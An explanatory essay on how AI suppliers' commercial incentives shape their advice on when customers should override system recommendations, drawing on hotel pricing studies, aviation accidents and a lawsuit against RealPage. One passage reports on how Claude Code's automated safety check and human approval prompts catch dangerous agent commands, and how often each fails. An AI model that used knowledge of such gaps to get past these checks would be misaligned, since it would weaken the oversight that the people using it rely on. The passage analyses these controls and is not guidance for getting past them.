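# How suppliers' incentives shape their advice on overriding AI systems

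## What override advice is and why a supplier may not be neutral

Hotels, hospitals, banks and other organisations buy software that recommends or makes decisions, such as what to charge for a room, whether a card payment looks fraudulent, or which patient needs a second look. The company that builds or sells the system is its supplier, and the organisation that uses it is the customer. The people whose payments or treatment are at stake are usually neither. In most of these systems, someone on the customer's side can still change or replace the output. This is called an override, and override advice is anything a supplier says or builds that indicates how often customers should override.

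Customers have good reason to ask suppliers for this advice, because suppliers know how the system works and see results from many customers. But the frequency of overrides also affects the supplier's business, because it influences who gets credit for good results, who pays for bad ones and how easily the customer can leave. The advice may still be right, but the customer often cannot tell whether it is.

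### Advice without a manual

Suppliers give override advice openly in manuals and training courses, and implicitly through default settings. In *Recommendations implicit in policy defaults*, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving, and found that people take a default as the recommended course of action. The defaults in those experiments came from policymakers, not software companies. But if a hotel manager finds that auto-accept (a setting that puts recommendations into effect without human review, usually within limits) is already switched on, they will probably assume the supplier recommends using it.

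The effort an override takes can also affect whether people make one. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine hotels that used a revenue management system, which is software that forecasts demand and recommends or sets prices. A manager could accept a set of recommended prices with one click, but had to open further screens and type in any different prices. This design may have been meant only for convenience, since saving managers' time was one of the product's main selling points, but it still steers them towards accepting the recommendations. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes a more general point about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It says that designers can deliberately choose how much an agent does alone, whatever it is capable of.

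Contract terms often conflict with the supplier's other advice on overriding. According to Hospitality Net's opinion piece *The hotel still owns its price. It just stopped setting it*, every vendor and every contract will say that the algorithm advises and the hotel decides, while in practice hotels accept nearly everything the algorithm recommends. Contracts are especially important in the European Union for now, because legislators have postponed the AI Act's duties for a large group of high-risk systems to December 2027, including Article 14's requirement that a human be able to override them. Until then, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the contract determines whether the human fallback is real, if anything does.

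Claims that customers accept "nearly everything" need some care, because the acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that customers follow, depends heavily on what one counts. When the managers whom Garcia and colleagues studied changed a price, they copied the recommendation exactly about 84% of the time. But they changed any given price only about once every 35 days, while the recommendation changed about once a week, so they did not act on most new recommendations. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user to approve individual commands and also whole plans of work. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

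### When an override pays

A customer should override an AI system when the expected gain from the human's knowledge exceeds the cost of review plus the expected loss from human error. Override advice from any source can be judged against this benchmark.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions. In 100 of them, the human has useful information that the system lacks, and acting on it gains $50 each time. If allowed to override freely, the human would also make 200 overrides on a hunch, losing $20 each time. This example ignores the cost of review for now.

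| What the human does | Overrides | Gain from informed overrides | Loss from uninformed overrides | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Overrides freely | 300 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Overrides only when informed | 100 | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |

A supplier could defend poor advice with a true statement. It could tell the customer never to override because two overrides in three lost money, but the customer would then forgo the $5,000 gained from the rest. It could also recommend overriding freely because overrides raised profit by $1,000 overall, even though that includes $4,000 in avoidable losses. The customer needs help telling the 100 cases where overriding pays off from the 200 where it loses money.

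Review costs can erase the gains from overriding. If someone must review all 1,000 decisions to find the 100, and each review costs $2, overriding freely now loses $1,000 and overriding only when informed makes $3,000. At $5 a review, the customer only breaks even, even with perfect judgement. So "never override" can be the right policy for a customer with expensive reviewers and small stakes, and a supplier who recommends it in that case is giving good advice.

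The example also shows that the override rate is a limited test of oversight. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on the use of AI by government agencies, proposes monitoring the rate and treats an official who never overrides as evidence that no meaningful oversight is taking place. That is a reasonable warning sign, but an official with nothing to add to the system's information should rarely override, and one who overrides 30% of the time may be mostly guessing.

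An override is informed only to the extent that it draws on knowledge the system does not already have. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the overlap between what the human and the AI know, from none to complete, and assumes that people treat overlapping evidence as if it were independent. When the overlap is small, access to the AI always helps the human. When the overlap is intermediate and the AI is weak, this double counting leads the human to decide worse than they would without seeing the AI's output. A hotel manager double counts if they raise prices for a concert that the system has already factored in from its events feed.

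Evidence from actual decisions gives some support to advice against overriding. A meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), cited in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), found that humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But that average leaves room for large exceptions. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who used a risk score to help screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline. The screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was a wrong estimate of the risk, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. However, *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on the algorithm when their own insight was more useful, and too little when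 it was less useful.

There is a further complication, which is that the customer is an organisation and the person with the override button is an employee. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a formal version of the benchmark that separates the two. In their model a worker hands a task to an AI system, may check the result, and redoes the task on finding an error. The net gain from checking is

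(1 − p) × f × [(b + l) × q − w] − v

where p is the chance that the AI is right, f the chance that the check catches an error, b the benefit of success, l the loss from failure, q the chance that the worker then gets the task right, w the cost of redoing it and v the cost of the check. The worker and the employer use the same formula with different numbers. In the paper's illustrative values the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Success instead of failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the employer counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a cost to itself. Take a worker for whom redoing the task costs 2.5 units, and a check that costs one unit and catches 30% of errors. The check brings the worker 0.84 units, less than it costs. It brings the employer almost 2 units at a cost of 0.3. The worker sensibly skips a check that the employer would want,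 and no bias or laziness comes into it.

Rewards can narrow this gap, but they have drawbacks. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experimental paper on incentives for human-AI teams, found that people who aren't rewarded for the effort of checking accept the AI's output by default, even where their own judgement would do better. Teams performed better when bonuses targeted the cases where human judgement adds most, but the bonuses also increased mental load and people finished fewer tasks. A supplier whose override advice is only "please review carefully" leaves the customer to arrange the rewards and manage the extra load and slower work.

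### What the supplier stands to gain

Credit attribution means assigning a good or bad result to the system, the human or outside conditions. It gives suppliers a reason to prefer few overrides. The company behind the system that Garcia and colleagues studied charged hotels a fixed fee, compared their revenue before and after they adopted its software, and used the comparison heavily in its marketing. If managers had replaced a third of the recommended prices, a sceptical buyer could question whether the software caused the increase. This motive is compatible with the customer's interests, since the comparison looks good only if revenue rises. A supplier with disappointing results, however, has some reason to welcome overrides, because it can blame them.

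Liability, meaning legal responsibility to pay for harm or loss, usually pushes suppliers to advise more checking. A supplier that has told customers to verify every output is in a better position if a customer doesn't and something goes wrong. The warning costs the supplier little, because the customer pays the reviewers. It may also prevent less harm than it appears to, because reviewers can defer too much to the AI. In a randomised study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, cited in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, this automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made with AI assistance.

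In the standard economic analysis of accidents, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes from Shavell (1987), liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost, and any party that bears no liability will invest too little in prevention. A supplier that has agreed to bear the loss therefore has different incentives from one that has not. It can no longer shift liability to somebody else by warning them to check everything, so it wants whatever amount of checking leaves the fewest errors for it to pay for, and it will want to discourage overrides that introduce errors. This brings its interests closer to the customer's, but as long as the customer pays for the reviewers' time, the supplier may still ask for more review than is worthwhile.

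Besides limiting its liability, a supplier may keep a human in charge to protect sales of its more expensive products. *Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026) models a provider that sells a range of AI products, each with a price and a ceiling on how much work the AI may do alone. Some customers gain more from delegation than others, and the provider cannot see which. If it raises the ceiling on the cheap version, that version becomes good enough for some customers who would have bought the expensive one, and the provider has to offer them a better deal on the expensive version to keep them. So it can profit from restricting the cheap version even when the AI is capable of more and the expected liability is low. The model is theoretical and does not show that any particular company does this. But it means that a rule such as "a person must approve each action" might reflect caution,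 legal exposure or pricing strategy.

Lock-in is a state in which leaving a supplier costs so much that the customer stays even when a rival is better. It can favour advice to override less or to override more, depending on where the customer's know-how ends up. Staff who rarely override may lose the ability to do the work unaided, which makes it hard for the customer to stop using the system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that even overseeing an automated system wears down the skills that oversight needs. Frequent intervention can bind a customer just as firmly if it takes the form of hundreds of thresholds, exceptions and house rules that exist only in one supplier's product and that somebody would have to rebuild elsewhere. A supplier that encourages customers to tailor everything is therefore not obviously less self-interested than one that tells them to leave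 the settings alone.

### The result nobody sees

Customers who suspect that a supplier's override advice is biased will find it hard to check against results, because they never see the result of the decision they didn't take. If a hotel manager accepts a recommended price of $140 and the room sells, the manager doesn't learn whether it would have sold at $160. If the manager charges $160 instead and the room stays empty, it might have stayed empty at $140 too. Similarly, a bank that blocks a payment may never find out whether the payment was genuine.

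Collecting more cases of the same sort does not help much. People override when something looks unusual, so the overridden cases already differ from the accepted ones. If they turn out worse, the overrides may have done damage, or the staff may have correctly picked out the difficult cases and handled them as well as possible. Comparisons over time are also ambiguous. If a hotel's revenue rises after it buys the software, the cause may be the software, a good summer or a competitor's closure. A holdout test avoids these problems by deciding at random how to handle some of the cases, but someone has to set it up. A supplier with hundreds of customers can do that far more easily than a family hotel with 50 rooms, and the supplier chooses what to publish.

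### Blame and the moral crumple zone

When an outcome is bad enough, people stop asking about average results and ask who was at fault. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a pattern in which a human with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

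One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without the human failures the accident would have been a minor incident, though its report also described systemic problems at the plant. By the benchmark, shutting off the pumps was a terrible override, but it was predictable given what the designers had chosen to show the operators. A supplier could cite the episode as proof that operators should not intervene, while a critic could use it to argue for better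 instruments.

Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the flight computer handed primary control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring such systems. One of them pulled the nose up into a stall. At the most extreme angles the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped, so each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. American coverage focused on the pilots' loss of control and mentioned only further down that Airbus had already begun to replace sensors of that type. US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can be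 counted as having failed.

The power to override is less useful than it looks in a contract. A clause that says "the customer makes the final decision" gives the customer's staff responsibility without giving them the time, information or authority to override the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds the same mismatch in current liability rules for AI agents, which expose to liability the supervisor who approves the last step but not the designer of the component that caused the error.

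The operator is not always blamed. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose, and press coverage and lawsuits targeted the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests two reasons: investigators had months to find the software fault before the press reported the story, and the technicians had almost no way of knowing that anything was wrong. Elish's argument is about public perceptions of blame, mostly American ones, rather than legal liability. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) examines legal liability using mock jurors. An AI system cannot pay damages, so some person or company has to absorb whatever share of the fault jurors assign to it. In the study's reference calculation, that share is 15%. If the company that deployed the system takes on all of it, the company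 bears 55% of the fault, the user 35% and the victim 10%. If it does not, the user pays more or the victim receives less.

### Judging a particular piece of advice

A supplier's motive is a reason to examine its advice more closely, but it doesn't show that the advice is bad. In the worked example, a supplier that wants credit for every dollar might urge the customer to stop the 200 uninformed overrides, which would serve the supplier and also leave the customer $4,000 better off. Going beyond suspicion requires knowing four things about each case: what the supplier advises, in its product and contract as well as in words; what it gains if customers follow that advice; what level of intervention independent evidence supports; and whether the advice changed when the incentive changed.

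Claude Code shows both the usefulness and the limits of these questions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) advised against requiring humans to approve every action an agent takes, on the grounds that this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Claude Code itself asked for such approvals by default, and in March Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called that default "purposefully conservative". In August, Anthropic replaced it with auto mode on most individual and team plans. In auto mode, an automated check blocks risky actions and allows the rest.

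The gain to Anthropic is plain enough. Auto mode makes models built for long tasks more practical to use, and the company reports that among its team and enterprise customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. (They chose to use it, so some of them may have been more productive to begin with.)

The evidence for the change is also substantial. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among routine prompts. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Because the experimenters had planted the commands, they knew the right answer and did not have to guess what the other choice would have led to. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and may have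 cared less than people who were. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about the security of such tools, accepted that constantly asking people for approval does not work, but noted that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation.

The timing also doesn't show whether better evidence or a stronger commercial motive changed the advice, because both arrived together. Between March and August, Anthropic strengthened the automated check, and long unattended runs became a bigger part of its product. Anthropic still recommends that users review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. A supplier worried about liability would give that advice, but so would anyone applying the benchmark, since missed errors in those commands do the most harm.

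## Hotel and airline pricing: advice to intervene rarely

Hotels cannot sell a room once the night has passed, and airlines cannot sell a seat once the plane has left, so both must decide every day whether to sell cheaply now or wait for someone who will pay more. Airlines were the first to hand much of this work to revenue management systems, and hotel chains followed. According to Koupriouchina's doctoral thesis on hotel forecasting, *Judgmental adjustments in revenue management* (2019), Marriott built its own system in the mid-1980s and used it to forecast demand for 160,000 rooms every day.

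Hotel and airline pricing systems first forecast how many people will want to book, then turn the forecast into recommended prices, or into limits on how many rooms or seats to sell at each price. Staff can intervene at either stage. Mohammed and Denizci Guillet's *Enhancing Revenue Management System Performance through Human-Algorithm Interaction* calls a change to the forecast or other data an input override, and a change to the final recommendation an output override. If a wedding party is about to book 30 rooms, a revenue manager can add the party to the forecast and let the system work out a new price, or can replace the recommended price of $150 with $180.

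At a large chain, pricing can be a full-time job covering several hotels. At the family-run hotels that Garcia and colleagues studied, it takes up only a small part of the manager's week. The manager logs in, sees the current and recommended price for each room type and arrival date, and decides which to change. A hotel with five room types that takes bookings a year ahead has more than 1,800 of these prices, too many to check every morning.

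### What suppliers advise

In its *One Yield version 2 Update* (2018), Marriott told the companies that run franchised hotels under its brands to avoid "excessive overrides". One Yield is Marriott's own revenue management system, and hotels had struggled with the new version. Marriott said users were still correcting outputs when they should have been managing inputs. It advised them to override only when they had specific information, such as a new special event, or "within reason", a phrase that leaves much to their judgment. It also said many users did not realise that frequent overrides make their demand forecast less accurate.

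Marriott also gave the management companies a dashboard on which they could check how often hotels overrode the system, and promised to push for greater adoption in 2019. (RealPage, which sells rent-pricing software to landlords, used human pricing advisors for a similar purpose.)

RoomPriceGenie, which sells pricing software to hotels, advises them to spend little time on pricing but still to intervene sometimes. In *Implementing your revenue management strategies when using an RMS* (2021), it told experienced managers that 15 minutes a week of oversight and adjustment would give them better pricing than "ten clones of yourself working full time". It said beginners could typically expect at least 15–20% more revenue just from switching a system on. But it also encouraged hotels to raise prices when there is a wedding at the property, and said that experienced managers do best when they have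 control over the algorithm.

Duetto, another supplier, advertises the customer's control. According to *Boost profits with revenue automation you can trust*, customers can choose which seasons, room types or dates run automatically. For example, they can let the system publish prices for stays more than 30, 60 or 90 days away and handle the nearer dates themselves. Duetto pushes harder towards automation in its articles for hoteliers. *Where multi property strategies go wrong* recommends "pricing by exception", which means no longer reviewing every rate by hand. *How independent hoteliers are breaking the reactive pricing cycle* lists the exceptions that need human judgement, including unexpected surges in bookings and aggressive moves by competitors, and calls the rest of the work "babysitting rates".

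According to an account on Hospitality Net, the hotel group H-Hotels switched off Duetto's AutoPilot during the pandemic because the system could not cope with the very short-term situation. Organisers then moved many trade fairs and congresses to early 2021. The hotels' staff, on short hours and busy with cancellations, did not notice, and the group took a large number of bookings at very low rates. It switched AutoPilot back on and asked for a way to automate only distant dates, which Duetto then built. Duetto changed its advice and product because a customer complained, not because of any known change in how it earns its money.

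Other hotel suppliers differ more in tone than in substance. In *Data informed decisions to increase revenue with IDeaS G3 revenue management system*, IDeaS product managers described their system to SoftwareReviews as "human AND machine". IDeaS now promises to explain recommendations and automate their execution. In Hospitality Net's *Decisions You Can Trust*, the company's chief evangelist describes low trust in AI as holding the industry back. Revenue Analytics' *GM vs. RMS* tells hotels more bluntly that general managers who override their system are "lighting revenue and time on fire". It also blames rival systems for not explaining their prices, and presents the company's own system as the solution.

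The usual advice to airlines is to leave the system's outputs alone. Tom Bacon, a consultant with 25 years in the business, describes buying a sophisticated system and consistently overriding it as "mismanaged" revenue management. In *When RM becomes revenue 'mismanagement'*, he advises analysts to adjust inputs such as the demand forecast, and to step in when demand changes sharply, because the systems are slow to react. To sell an alternative, the supplier FLYR points out that an analyst who adjusts the demand forecast in a typical airline system does not know how the adjustment will affect the price.

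People with no system to sell give similar advice. *Judgmental adjustments*, a chapter in an OTexts forecasting textbook, recommends adjusting a statistical forecast only when the forecaster has important information the model lacks, and warns that small adjustments tend to make forecasts worse. In *DO'S and DON'TS of Hotel Revenue Management Systems*, Denizci Guillet and Mohammed suggest that hotels in normal times can override up to about 20% of recommendations, and should consider reconfiguring the system if they consistently override more. They find no overrides just as concerning as too many, a point suppliers rarely make. The 20% figure comes from interviews and the two academics' experience, so it is closer to a rule of thumb than a measurement.

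### What suppliers gain

Hotel franchisors commonly charge a percentage of room revenue. If Marriott does too, its incentive is fairly healthy, since it gains from its advice only when the hotel's revenue rises. Marriott reported "a 1.4 RevPAR lift" (revenue per available room) among hotels on the new system, but did not say whether 1.4 was a percentage or what it had compared the hotels with. If the lift was 1.4% and the fee is 5%, a hotel with $5 million in room revenue would take in an extra $70,000, of which Marriott would get $3,500.

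A franchisor paid a share of revenue can gain from a price that lowers the hotel's profit, because the hotel bears the operating costs. Suppose a hotel can sell 60 rooms at $150 or 72 rooms at $130, and each occupied room costs $40 to clean and service. The lower price brings in $360 more revenue, but the 12 extra rooms cost $480. A franchisor that takes 5% of revenue gains $18 from the lower price, and the hotel is $138 worse off after paying the fee. If the system recommends $130, a manager who overrides it to keep the price at $150 is right, even though revenue falls. It is unknown whether One Yield makes such recommendations. Garcia and colleagues reasoned that an algorithm built to maximise revenue instead of profit would recommend prices on the low side, but they did not find this pattern in the nine hotels they studied.

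Suppliers that charge a fixed fee benefit from advising hotels to intervene rarely because it helps them market their systems. A system that needed an hour of correction a day would be hard to sell to a 50-room hotel, and a large rise in revenue after adoption helps the supplier win the next customer.

RoomPriceGenie published its figure of 15–20% in May 2021 without giving a source. Any hotel that switched on a system in 2020 and compared that year with 2021 would have counted the recovery from the pandemic as a benefit of the software. The figure is also high compared with other claims. In *Man vs machine on the battlefield of airline revenue management*, Bacon mentions a gain of 5% or more from a sophisticated airline system, and says airlines cannot achieve it without skilled analysts who intervene when appropriate. A small hotel that used to charge the same price all summer could plausibly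 gain more than an airline, but even then the figure would show only that using a pricing system is better than using none, not that spending 15 minutes a week on it is better than spending two hours.

Marriott claimed, more directly on overrides, that hotels had seen a significant uplift when they took steps to follow the recommendations. This comparison has a selection problem, because managers may follow the system more closely in hotels where it already works well, such as those with steady demand and plenty of past data. Hotels with unusual demand would then override more and perform worse, but the overrides would not be the cause.

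### Do overrides spoil the forecast?

Marriott's claim that frequent overrides damage the forecast could simply mean that managers' corrections to the forecast are often wrong. It could also mean that overriding a price changes which bookings come in, and the system then learns from distorted data.

The second problem depends on how the supplier has built the system. Suppose it recommends $150, the manager charges $200, and the room stays empty. If the system records only that the room went unsold, it will forecast too little demand for the same night next year, but if it also records the $200 price, it learns about demand at a price it would not have recommended. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) describes a system of the second kind. The human accepts each recommended price with some probability and otherwise sets their own, and the algorithm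 learns from the outcome in both cases.

Overrides can even improve what the system learns. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) summarises a theoretical study by Maxime Cohen and co-authors, in which a human and an algorithm together can earn more than either alone. The human's judgement must differ enough from the algorithm's to teach it something, but not be so biased that it cancels out the algorithm's value. Early interventions are the most useful for learning, while later ones are worth making mainly to correct errors. PhocusWire's *Why AI pricing fails hotels*, a trade opinion piece, says managers often override more than half of the recommendations, but unlike Marriott, it blames systems that do not learn from those overrides. If a system does have this flaw, "stop overriding" may still be good advice for its users, but the supplier is asking them to work around a weakness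 in its own product.

There is good evidence on the simpler problem. Koupriouchina, van der Rest and Schwartz (2023), in *Judgmental Adjustments of Algorithmic Hotel Occupancy Forecasts*, analysed about 20 million forecasts from 1,752 hotels in 232 chains. More frequent overrides were associated with less accurate forecasts for transient guests, who book individually, but with more accurate forecasts for group bookings and during special events.

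This fits Marriott's specific advice much better than its slogan. Marriott told hotels to override for special events and to keep a daily forecast of group bookings up to date for the whole next year, which is a lot of manual work. Koupriouchina and colleagues found that intervention helps in both areas. The general warning that frequent overrides damage the forecast holds only for individual bookings. These findings are correlations, but if people tend to override in difficult cases, overrides would look worse than they are, so this tendency cannot easily explain why they look good for groups.

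*Hotel room rates* (2019), Leiden University's summary of Koupriouchina's thesis, reports that adjustments made close to the date of stay improved accuracy more than early ones. This does not conflict with Cohen's finding, because "early" here means long before the guest arrives, while in Cohen's model it means before the algorithm has learned much. The thesis also tried 17 measures of accuracy on more than 2,000 forecasts from a five-star hotel in the Netherlands, and the measures gave contradictory results. A supplier that says overrides reduce accuracy should therefore say which measure it used.

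Even a large change in the demand forecast may hardly affect revenue. In 2016, United Airlines left the forecast unchanged in one set of markets, doubled the local demand forecast in a second, and raised the local and connecting forecasts by 20% in a third. The outcomes differed by 0.2%. *4 metrics for measuring airline revenue performance*, by Bacon, finds this hard to explain, since a much higher forecast should make the system hold back more seats for expensive fares. If the forecast was right, revenue should have risen, and if it was wrong, planes should have left with more empty seats. United's president attributed the result to having "a big complicated system". The test is equally strong evidence against analysts' belief that their forecast adjustments earn a lot of money and against the claim that such adjustments do a lot of damage. Bacon adds that most airlines do not run tests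 like this and do not know whether their adjustments pay.

### Why a recommendation might exaggerate

Garcia and colleagues argue that the recommendations themselves may be distorted to get managers to act. Their data cover nine hotels, eight of them in resorts, over about 14 months, and include almost 6 million daily observations of prices and recommendations and some 60,000 bookings. The supplier, an anonymous European company with hundreds of independent hotels as customers, provided the data.

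In their model, the best price for a room changes for three reasons, and the total change since the last update is

p* = x + y + z

where x is the part that the algorithm can detect from bookings, competitors' prices, the weather and so on. The manager can find out y by giving the price some attention. (Their example is that the hotel's chef is on leave.) Finding out z takes further thought. Profit falls with the square of the gap between the actual price and p*, so a pricing error that is twice as large costs four times as much.

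The manager first looks at the current price and the recommendation. Leaving the price alone takes no further attention. To copy the recommendation, the manager must learn y, which takes some attention. To set a different price, the manager must also learn z, which takes more. Because the manager's time is valuable, leaving a slightly wrong price in place is often sensible.

The supplier and the manager both want the hotel to earn more, but only the manager spends time on price changes, so the supplier would like prices to change more often than the manager finds worthwhile. It can encourage this by exaggerating, because a recommendation further from the current price implies that the hotel is losing more money by not acting. If the best price has risen by 5%, a recommendation to raise it by 6% is more likely to get the manager's attention. The supplier cannot exaggerate much, since managers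 usually copy the recommendation and the hotel then charges the wrong price. In equilibrium, the gain from more frequent updates just offsets the loss from larger errors. Managers in the model know how much the supplier exaggerates on average, but copying the recommendation takes less effort than working out the right price.

The main evidence for this comes from the prices that managers set by hand. When the recommended price changed by 10%, they changed the actual price by only about 7.2% on average, a pass-through of 0.72. If exaggeration alone explained this, the recommendations would overstate changes by a factor of 1.39. But managers are most likely to set their own price when they know something that contradicts the recommendation, which also lowers the pass-through. After allowing for this, Garcia and colleagues estimate a factor of 1.2. They give a range of 1.05 to 1.5 for individual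 hotels, although their detailed estimates imply a somewhat wider range of about 1.08 to 1.67.

The researchers inferred the supplier's exaggeration from how managers behaved, assuming that managers correctly judge how far to trust the recommendations. They could not observe it directly because they had no access to the algorithm and did not know the true best price on any day. An overly cautious manager who always moved about three quarters of the way to the recommended price would produce a similar pass-through with an algorithm that did not exaggerate. Some other patterns favour the model. Managers copied the recommendation more often when it was further from the current price, including in 95% of updates where it had moved by over 10%, whereas in standard models of advice people become more suspicious of extreme recommendations. The estimates were also similar when the researchers dropped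 the requirement that the supplier's exaggeration be optimal. I think some exaggeration is plausible, but I would treat the figure of 1.2 as rough.

### What full delegation would save

Garcia and colleagues then use the model to ask what would happen if the hotels let the algorithm set prices by itself. They start from the profit a hotel would lose, compared with perfect pricing, if it never changed its prices at all. With managers in charge, the hotels avoid only 1–2% of that loss. Full delegation would avoid 4–36%, depending on the hotel. These are percentages of the loss from mispricing, and say nothing about how much total revenue would rise. For a hotel that would lose $100,000 a year by never changing its prices, the results look like this:

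| Who sets the prices | Remaining loss from mispricing |
|---|---|
| Nobody changes them | $100,000 |
| The manager, with recommendations | $98,000 to $99,000 |
| The algorithm alone | $64,000 to $96,000 |
| Someone with perfect information | $0 |

About 80% of the gain from delegation comes from changing prices more often. Another 10% comes from removing the exaggeration, which would no longer serve a purpose, so an algorithm that kept exaggerating would do nearly as well. The last 10% comes from processing information without effort.

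The case for delegation is that managers seldom find it worth their time to use what they know, even though they can have more of the relevant information than the algorithm. In the model, an algorithm working alone removes exactly the share of the loss that comes from x, the part of the best price it can detect. The figure of 4–36% is therefore also the algorithm's share of the relevant information, and only the manager can get the other 64–96%. When a manager is well informed and has time to spare, the same model favours leaving the manager in charge.

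The result supports suppliers' advice less than it first appears to, because most suppliers recommend a mixture, with the system handling routine prices and the manager stepping in for exceptions. Garcia and colleagues mention that some companies offer this arrangement, but they estimate only the two extremes. A mixture should beat full delegation if managers step in only when they know something important, but the study cannot show how often that would happen.

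The estimate also depends on why managers leave prices alone. If they do it because guests dislike frequent price changes, the estimate overstates the loss. The researchers doubt this explanation, because guests cannot tell whether a manager copied a price or worked it out, yet working it out appears to cost far more. Their sample is small, and they chose hotels with long experience of the system. Larger hotels with full-time revenue managers may well face lower costs.

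Garcia and colleagues suggest that responsibility partly explains why the supplier does not offer delegation, even if delegation is much better. As long as the manager makes the final decision, the algorithm's designer largely escapes liability for poor advice. Letting managers override the algorithm may also help sales. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people were more willing to hand pricing to an algorithm when they could override it. A supplier can therefore gain both from including an override button and from persuading customers to use it rarely.

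### Which overrides help

Airlines had evidence that human judgement was valuable in forecasting long before the current systems. Koupriouchina lists Zeni (2003) among five airline studies that found this. Zeni's work dates from a period when analysts got more credit than algorithms for an airline's revenue, and it is little guide to how much analysts would add to a system built today. It does show that advice to leave the system alone was never the only respectable view in the industry.

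More recently, Mohammed and Denizci Guillet (2025), in *Application of heuristics to revenue management systems override decision-making*, interviewed 20 revenue management professionals and surveyed 172 about how they decide to override, focusing on two habits. Anchoring means adjusting towards a reference point, such as last year's rates or a revenue target, and in the interviews it was mostly associated with input overrides. Overconfidence means trusting one's own knowledge of the market over the system, and it was mostly associated with typing in a different price. Managers who reported more anchoring also reported better hotel performance, while those who reported more overconfidence reported worse performance.

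This is only weak support for the advice to manage inputs and leave outputs alone. The correlations with performance were only about 0.2 in either direction, and the main measure of performance was the managers' own opinion, although a check against the room rates and occupancy they reported gave similar results. Managers who anchored more also rated their overrides as less effective, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Nearly three quarters of the respondents worked in five-star hotels, which are very different from the family businesses that Garcia and colleagues studied.

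The interviews better explain where the habits come from. Some managers changed inputs because they believed the system would learn from the changes, and others because company policy required it. One interviewee, a consultant who had co-founded a revenue management system, described a performance target that limited the number of overrides, "which I don't like but must comply with". Such a limit stops a manager who has used up the month's overrides from raising prices for a concert the system has missed. It also does nothing about a manager who makes only a few overrides, all of them wrong.

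Software design can change the number of overrides even without a policy on them. Schwartz and Cohen, in *Hotel revenue-management forecasting*, gave 57 experienced revenue managers the same forecasts through four different interfaces. Those whose computer appeared to work slowly and showed no chart adjusted the forecasts about half as much as one of the groups with a fast computer. The forecasts were no better, so if overrides fell after a redesign, a supplier could not conclude that its customers had become better at judging when to intervene.

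Hotels lack a record of which overrides worked. Mohammed and Denizci Guillet note that the industry still has no well-developed objective measure of this. Field experiments can provide one, as *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing* showed with more than 700,000 products at the online retailer Zalando. One of Koupriouchina's recommendations, according to Leiden University, is more modest: managers should log the reason for each override, and suppliers should report how well overrides worked, by type and by reason. Suppliers already hold most of the data. Marriott's dashboard showed the management companies how often a hotel overrode the system, but managers cannot tell from a count which overrides to stop making.

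## RealPage: from pressing landlords to accept to stressing their freedom to refuse

RealPage, which supplies rent-pricing software, allegedly did more than count landlords' overrides of its recommendations. The Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords fed confidential data into its software and used the recommendations to align their rents. In January 2025 the plaintiffs added six large landlords as defendants, and two more states joined the suit.

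The Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) reprints the amended complaint alongside a proposed settlement. The complaint describes in unusual detail how a supplier can press its customers to accept recommendations. RealPage denies wrongdoing and settled with the department before trial, so the complaint's claims remain allegations.

### The morning's three choices

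According to the complaint, landlords use RealPage's two main systems, YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management, at properties with about 3 million apartments. Every night the software forecasts how many apartments of each floor plan (a group of similar apartments in a building) will fall vacant and how many people will apply for them. It recommends a new rent if leasing is ahead of or behind the forecast, or if rents at competing buildings have changed.

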